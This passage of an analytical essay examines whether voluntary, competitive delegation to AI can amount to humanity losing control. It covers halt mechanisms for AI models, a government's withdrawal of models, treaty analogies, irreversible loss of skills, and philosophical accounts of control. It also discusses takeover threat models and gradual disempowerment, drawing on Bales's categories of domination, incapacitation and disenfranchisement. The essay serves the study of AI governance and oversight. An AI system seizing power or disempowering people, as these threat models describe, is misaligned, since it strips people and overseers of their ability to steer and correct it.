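The existing ways to stop or reverse an automated process differ greatly in how much they can reach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a central system can stop the model output of any OpenAI job within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a very pure form of regulative control, but it covers only OpenAI's own systems. If OpenAI stopped all its jobs, its competitors' models would keep running, and its customers might switch to them within days.

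A government has more power to intervene. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

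The episode shows that a state can quickly take a powerful system away from a company that would rather keep it on the market. We can learn much less from it about the state's control over what AI does to the economy. People who lost access to one company's models could still use another's, so the government, like Joan, could change which models people used but had little influence over whether they used any.

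It is also unclear how well the government was steering. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary system that acts after the fact, and suggested that the administration may have been pursuing a feud with Anthropic. The article reports that Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Without seeing the framework, companies can hardly adjust to it, and the public cannot tell whether officials are applying it well.

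Trading halts cover a whole market, whoever owns the programs in it. Since the 2010 flash crash, US regulators have tightened the rule for shares, so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during most of the trading day now stops trading across the market for fifteen minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. No trader has to trust the others to stop, because the exchanges stop them all at once. The halt gives people time to think, but it does not set a price, and trading must eventually start again. It also depends on so many of the trades passing through the exchanges, and claims firms have no similar place where somebody could pause them all.

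International declarations can include many more parties but give them very little power. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alerts would give a group more of the knowledge it needs, but a signatory that wanted to slow down would still not know at what point the others had to do the same.

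The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the best example of collective regulative control over a worldwide outcome. These chemicals were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and no manufacturer or country could have saved the ozone layer by giving them up alone. The treaty set dates for cutting production and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. A fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

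The treaty also shows why monitoring and enforcement have to continue after everyone has agreed. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The parties could detect the breach because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, where instruments far from the source can measure it.

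Delegation to AI would be much harder to govern in this way. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes that did the same job. Millions of people and firms delegate to AI for many purposes, and no instrument can measure from a distance how much judgement an office has handed over. A treaty could more easily cover the few companies that train the most advanced models. It would then control which models people can use, but would control what they delegate only indirectly.

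### When it is too late to turn back

The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage that the ozone layer slowly repairs itself once people stop damaging it. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment published in 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Lost skills don't come back by themselves, because someone has to teach them.

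The claims trade started with 600 assessors, of whom 20 retire each year. Suppose, generously, that all the firms agree to start training again, that a newcomer has to work beside an experienced assessor for three years, that each assessor can teach one newcomer at a time and never slows the training down, and that newcomers begin to teach as soon as they qualify.

| Year in which training restarts | Assessors still working | Years until there are 600 again |
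|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 6 |
| 20 | 200 | 9 |
| 25 | 100 | 15 |
| 26 | 80 | 18 |
| 27 | 60 | Never, by this method |

In year 27, sixty assessors are still working, but none will stay another three years, so nobody can complete the training. The firms can no longer restore the trade, even though it still seems to be staffed. A regulator that waited until assessors were scarce could easily act too late.

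"Never" is too strong if people can learn another way, such as from old files, teachers hired from abroad or the AI systems themselves, though nobody could be sure that the systems taught them correctly. The United States had to recover a lost skill of this kind when it needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process had survived from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The government eventually made the material again, after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. But it had only one product to recover and a very strong reason to pay. An industry that had lost many skills at once would have more to recover and, with cheap AI doing the work, less reason to pay for it.

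The number of firms needed to change the outcome also depends on when they act. Any five of the ten firms can save the training system before it collapses. Afterwards, even all ten may fail, because nobody may be left to teach. Software, by contrast, is easy to bring back. Anthropic could restore its withdrawn models in July because it still had them. This difference makes delegation seem safer than it is, since an owner who can switch the AI off or on in a minute may assume that the decision to use it is just as easy to undo.

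Institutions can lose their abilities in a similar way. Suppose a competition authority lets AI handle its investigations and stops hiring investigators. The authority keeps all its legal powers and can still order firms to stop what they are doing. But once the last experienced investigators have left, its officials may no longer be able to tell when such an order is needed, or whether a firm has obeyed it. To regain that ability, the authority would have to train people before it could supervise anyone, and firms would have little reason to wait while it did so.

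## Whether voluntary delegation can amount to losing control

The competition authority stopped hiring investigators because AI did their work, and it chose each step itself. If a whole society can lose control in the same way, it may happen without the fight people usually expect to see, in which an invader, a dictator or a rebellious machine seizes power.

The argument that this is possible runs as follows:

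1. People control an outcome only if it responds to human reasons and leads back to someone who understands it and can answer for it. On a stronger reading, they control it only if they could change it.
2. Firms, agencies and individuals that delegate to AI in competition with one another can produce outcomes that fail these tests.
3. They can do so even though every delegation is voluntary and every delegator can revoke it.
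4. People can therefore lose control of an outcome although nothing takes it from them.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues come close to this conclusion in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They write that humanity's loss of control is often a gradual build-up of local delegations, many of them rational, and they connect this with Kulveit and colleagues' idea of gradual disempowerment.

### Revoking a decision and reversing its effects

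Earlier examples give good reason to think competitive delegation can produce outcomes that fail the tests. The ten firms that wore down their shared pool of skill got a result that none of their owners wanted for the industry. Before the flash crash, nobody both understood the danger and had the job of preventing it.

It is less obvious how people can lose control through decisions they are free to revoke. Suppose a village shop closes because most villagers have started ordering their groceries online. Nobody made them switch, and any of them can stop ordering online tomorrow, but the shop will still be gone. If they all stopped together, somebody might open a new one, but only if the villagers could convince a shopkeeper that they would keep coming. Each villager can revoke their own decision, but none of them can reverse the combined effect of everyone's decisions alone, and perhaps they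 can't do so together either.

Even a single delegation can be harder to revoke than it looks. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat the use of AI in public administration as a special case of delegation. They highlight three tensions, which concern whether people can understand the decisions, challenge them, and reverse the delegation. The competition authority could end its AI contract, but it would have nobody to do the work, so a critic could fairly say it was no longer free to revoke the delegation. The village shop is a better model for the argument because every villager stays free throughout.

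Delegation is also voluntary only for the people who delegate. An assessor who loses her job to software did not choose the change, and neither did a child born after the last assessor retired. One could say that other people's decisions took something from them. The argument's more surprising claim is that delegators themselves may lose control of something they care about through choices nobody forced on them.

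However, the argument's premises show at most that people do not control certain outcomes. To have lost control, people must also have controlled those outcomes before, and the premises do not establish this.

### Delegating as a way of staying in control

People can control a task better by handing it over. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, point out that tennis players who have mastered the game no longer need to look at the racket to hit the ball. They pay less attention to the stroke because they have become better at it. Delegating to machines can also increase control. If the lights in an office corridor switch themselves on and off, workers no longer waste electricity through laziness or forgetfulness. They arguably have more control over how much energy they use, even though they no longer operate the lights.

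Control is a capacity, which is different from the activity of controlling. A security guard who watches the front door of a bank all night is controlling, but if robbers can tunnel in from below, she has no real control over whether they get in. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) named the puzzle that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that machines are taking control away.

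The amount of delegation is a poor measure of lost control, because delegating can also increase control. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move the whole herd without directing each sheep. An owner who lets software handle routine claims may likewise gain control of her firm, since she gets accurate assessments and more time to think about where the business is going.

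The best reply comes from the same chapter that makes the objection, where Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that delegation empowers people only as long as they keep overall control of the system. For the corridor lights, this means that the people concerned take part in the decision and can reverse it. A department that voted for automatic lights and could vote against them at a later meeting has control, even without an off switch. But if the university's administrators installed the lights and the staff have no influence over the decision, the staff don't have control, whether or not they like the lights.

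In an economy, each owner decides only how much her own firm delegates to AI. She can reverse that decision, but nobody decides how many assessors the trade as a whole should have. Delegation may therefore increase each firm's control over its own business without giving anyone control over the combined result. A government could make that decision for the whole trade, and where it does, the objection that voluntary delegation is not a loss of control is much stronger.

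Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio add in a footnote that people's delegating to a system normally suggests it does the job better than they would, but that market pressure can lead them to delegate even if the system is no more effective or reliable. When firms delegate to keep up with competitors, the spread of AI is weaker evidence that anyone has gained control.

Di Nucci also applies his paradox to politics. According to a description of his book in The Living Library, people delegate power to representatives to improve democratic government, but recent populist revolts show that voters feel disempowered by it. Those voters can still remove their representatives at the next election, whereas people have no scheduled date for deciding whether to keep relying on AI.

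### Responsible, but no longer in control

People who freely delegated may be responsible for the results without still being in control. A drunk driver is responsible for an accident because he chose to drink, but he is not in control of the car when he fails to brake. Having been sober when he made that choice does not make him less dangerous to a pedestrian in front of the car.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio make a similar point about a political leader who approves the use of autonomous drones that nobody can shut down. The leader may be responsible for what the drones do but no longer controls them.

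A generation that delegated too much could be in the same position, if it could have foreseen the result. Its members would be responsible for that result but unable to change it. Their children would be more like passengers asleep in the back of the car, who have neither control nor responsibility.

### Was there any control to lose?

Some people argue that humans cannot lose control because they never had it. Chin and colleagues discuss a sophisticated version of this view by the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a complex system such as politics from outside. In their view, an outsider can only disturb the system, observe how it responds and try to shape the conditions in which it operates.

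But someone who understands a system well enough to do this, and can reliably bring about the results they want, has a good deal of control. Chin and colleagues make this reply, and add that giving up the word "control" means losing a way to distinguish people who can steer a system from those who cannot.

Economic history suggests that people can steer an economy without understanding all of it or directing every decision. In 1980, US consumer prices rose by more than 13%. The central bank, under Paul Volcker, pushed interest rates to around 20%. This caused a severe recession in which unemployment passed 10%, but by 1983 inflation was close to 3%. Volcker could not tell firms what to charge, and nobody understood the whole economy, yet officials chose a direction, acted on it, and got roughly what they wanted. If AI systems made most decisions about prices and borrowing, and did not respond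 to interest rates as people do, a later central bank might not be able to do the same. That would be a loss, even though Volcker's control was crude and painful.

The objection succeeds against one version of the argument. If controlling an economy requires someone who understands all of it and can answer for all of it, people lacked control long before AI. The argument has to use the same standard before and after people delegate, and it works best if control means the power to change an outcome. People have clearly had some of that power and could end up with less.

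The objection also shows that losing control differs from losing the chance to gain it. The ten firms could have saved their training system by acting together, but if they had no way of organising themselves, they did not yet have collective regulative control. In that case, when the system collapsed, they lost only the chance to gain it. That loss may matter just as much to the people affected, but this is a weaker conclusion than the argument's own.

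### Control in fewer hands

Control may pass to the few people who run the leading states and AI companies, as one critic of Kulveit and colleagues predicts. It would then be wrong to say that humans had lost control.

Much depends on which humans one means. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination.** AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they would not otherwise do.
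- **Incapacitation.** People lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can't get food, shelter or company.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales mainly discusses takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He mentions that widespread use of AI might also make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, but sets that possibility aside. His categories are still useful for analysing it, because people can lose influence over civilisation even if no AI system seizes power.

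Bales defines disenfranchisement at the level of humanity as a species. If a single dictator decided everything on a whim, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. But nearly everyone alive would have lost their say, so this definition can miss the loss that most people would care about. Bales recognises this danger separately, as a case in which some people use AI to seize power from everyone else.

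The objection also wrongly assumes that when one person loses control, someone else must gain it. Chin and colleagues give the example of two booksellers on Amazon who let software set their prices. One program charged slightly less than the competitor, and the other charged about 27% more. As the programs responded to each other, the price of a single book rose to more than $23 million. Neither seller could sell the book at that price, and neither had gained any power over the other. Both could have changed their prices by hand at any time, but while they left pricing to the software, nobody was controlling it.

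Even a few very powerful companies might not control what people use their products for. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate from late 2025 that three companies held 88% of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. The paper treats this concentration mainly as a risk that many firms could fail at once. A company with such a large share could cause enormous disruption by switching off its models, but its power would be limited in the way an electricity company's is, which can black out a town but can't decide what the town's factories make.

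It is unclear which of these outcomes is more likely. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to choose the economy's direction, whereas a merger or an alliance with a government could make it easier. Concentrated power and a complete absence of control require different remedies, because a public trying to regain influence needs to know whether anyone else holds it.

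### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues start with people, whereas the accounts so far start with a system and describe how people are connected to it. They think people need the ability to get what they want, which may or may not involve controlling particular things. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

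The definition excludes goals that people could reach only by luck, such as winning the lottery. It also excludes goals that will be met whatever anyone does. Wanting the sun to rise, for example, does not give anyone control over it.

Whoever sets the goal is the *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to achieve it is the *system*. An entity can be one person, a company, or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. To be in control, it needs four things:

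- **The ability to set and change goals.** A traveller stuck in traffic can book a later flight. One who refuses to change plans may lose the whole holiday.
- **A working control loop.** The system has to sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then check the result. A driver can fail at any stage, by not seeing a child in the road, by deciding not to slow down on ice, or by braking too late.
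- **Requisite variety.** The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby used this term for having enough capacity to cope with whatever the environment produces. A heater that works on a mild day may be too weak for a blizzard.
- **Goal alignment.** The parts of the system must not work against the whole. A delivery company loses control of its deliveries if a driver steals the parcels, although the driver is very much in control.

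These requirements can conflict. A company that makes its drivers follow strict rules gets better alignment but leaves them less able to deal with the unexpected.

Chin and colleagues express the definition as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably achieve it. An entity controls a goal if it has a system available for which the function returns "yes". It is in control more generally if it only sets goals and chooses systems for which the function returns "yes". An entity can therefore control one goal but not another, and the question "are humans in control?" can't be answered without specifying which humans and which goals.

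The framework gives different results for individuals, organised groups and humanity. The evidence cited for individuals comes from experiments in which people practised problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. On fractions, these people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. In the short term, they had less capacity than if they had not delegated.

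One example of an organised group delegating to AI is the payments company Klarna, which replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries quickly, but service on unusual cases deteriorated. The chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna's control loop worked in the end, because the company noticed the problem, changed its goal and acted. It could recover partly because many people elsewhere still knew how to do the job. If every company had delegated the same work to AI for twenty years, Klarna might have found nobody to hire.

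Humanity is the hardest case because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. Chin and colleagues nevertheless cite the recovery of the ozone layer as an example of humanity sensing a problem, making a decision and acting. They say that humanity's goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and that one can infer an entity's goals from its behaviour. But if an observer infers humanity's goals from what the economy does, the economy will always seem to be achieving them. Detecting a loss of control therefore requires separate evidence of what people want, such as votes, surveys or public debate.

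### An economy that works well and cannot change course

Imagine a country whose people have voluntarily, step by step, let AI systems run most firms, set most prices and advise every ministry. They are healthy, safe and comfortable, and they say they are happy. If they want more trains and fewer cars, they get them. But if most of them decided to accept slower growth and do more of the work themselves, the government could pass a law, yet nobody would know how to run the factories without the AI systems. The country would run short of food before anyone learned. Nobody has tried to make such a change, because people like things as they are.

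They resemble Locke's man, who is content to stay in a locked room. The accounts of control judge their situation as follows:

| Account | Do people control the economy's direction? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | No, if the relevant reasons include the wish for a different kind of economy | It responds to what shoppers want but not to that wish |
| Tracing | Only if somebody understands the economy and accepts that they must answer for it | It does not require the power to change anything |
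| Regulative control | No | People cannot bring about a different result |
| Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio | No | People have no way to reverse the decision, however well it serves them |
| Chin and colleagues | No | People cannot set a new direction as a goal and achieve it |

Whether this economy tracks people's reasons depends on whose reasons count and which ones. An economist who looked only at consumer demand would say that it tracks them very well, while someone who also considered people's views about how they want to live and work would say that it does not. If it tracked *all* such reasons, people could redirect it just by changing their minds, and the example would no longer be about an economy that nobody can redirect.

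In the original story, people lack guidance control over the economy because nobody is steering it, so they are closer to passengers. They would have guidance control only if the story were different. Suppose parliament debated the country's direction every year and kept it for good reasons, without knowing that it had no alternative. Its deliberation would respond to reasons, and its decisions would help to explain why the economy continued as it did. Parliament would then be like the driver who steers right without knowing that her car could not go left.

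Under Chin and colleagues' framework, people may not control even the good things they receive. They all want to eat, and the economy feeds them reliably. If the economy is still their system, working for them as a thermostat does, they control that goal. But if it would feed them no matter what they did, food is a foregone conclusion, like the sunrise, and they do not control it. The answer depends on whether the economy is something people use or part of the environment they live in, and in this example it seems much closer to the environment.

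Chin and colleagues' framework has no equivalent of the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the results and can answer for them. Under their definition, a company could be in control because it set goals and achieved them, even if no individual in it met that condition. A team of engineers might meet it by understanding the economy thoroughly and accepting that the public could hold them to account, yet not be in control because they were unable to change the economy. People who want both an answerable person and the power to change course would have to require each separately.

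By Bales's categories, these people are largely disenfranchised, because they have little influence over where their civilisation is going, but they are not incapacitated, because they can build good lives. It is less clear whether AI dominates them. Bales describes a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. The AI systems in the example also benefit people, but the players agreed to have a coach, whereas each person in the country agreed only to their own small delegation. On a stricter view that Bales also discusses, having illegitimate power over people is domination even if nobody ever uses it.

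### If life is good, does control matter?

Many people would happily live in that country. They may reasonably question the value of control if the alternative is a poorer and more dangerous country whose direction they can change.

According to Chin and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that self-control is usually good, while control over other people, as in slavery, is not. This distinction is hard to apply to an economy, which consists largely of what people do. Citizens who jointly change the rules they all live by exercise something like self-control, but a government that tells each person where to work is controlling other people. A society can therefore have too much control over its economy, and the power to redirect the economy is most valuable when the people affected share it.

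Some philosophers value this kind of power for its own sake. Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, including a say in politics, among the capabilities that a dignified life requires. On her view, people in the comfortable country would be missing something even if nothing ever went wrong there. This will not convince people who care only about results, but they still have reason to worry about how long the good results will last.

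Suppose, purely for illustration, that the economy nobody can redirect gives people 100 units of wellbeing a year. An economy they can redirect gives them an average of 90, because people make slower decisions and have to correct their mistakes. Each year there is a chance p that the first economy's direction stops suiting people, perhaps because their values or circumstances have changed. After that, it gives them 20 units a year for good. Its expected wellbeing in year t is

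20 + 80 × (1 − p)^t.

| Year | Expected wellbeing if p = 2% | Expected wellbeing if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 |
| 7 | 89 | 99 |
| 30 | 64 | 98 |
| 100 | 31 | 92 |

The economy that nobody can redirect falls behind after seven years if the risk is 2%, but stays ahead for more than 130 years if the risk is 0.1%. Good results today are very weak evidence of which risk people face, because both economies look almost the same in the first year.

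The calculation favours control on the assumption that people always correct their mistakes. But they might use their power to make a disastrous change they can't undo, such as starting a nuclear war. Someone who thought this more likely than a permanent mismatch between people and their AI systems would prefer the economy that nobody can redirect. A society could also try to keep the power to change course but make it slow and difficult to use, as many countries do with the power to amend their constitutions.

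Bales leaves open whether every form of disempowerment is bad, but suggests that people may need to judge it differently before and after they create the AI systems involved. Once people live in the comfortable country, trying to take back control might cause more suffering than it prevented. People who have not yet built such a country can still compare it with other arrangements, including ones that offer most of the same benefits and keep enough skilled workers for people to take back control if they change their minds.
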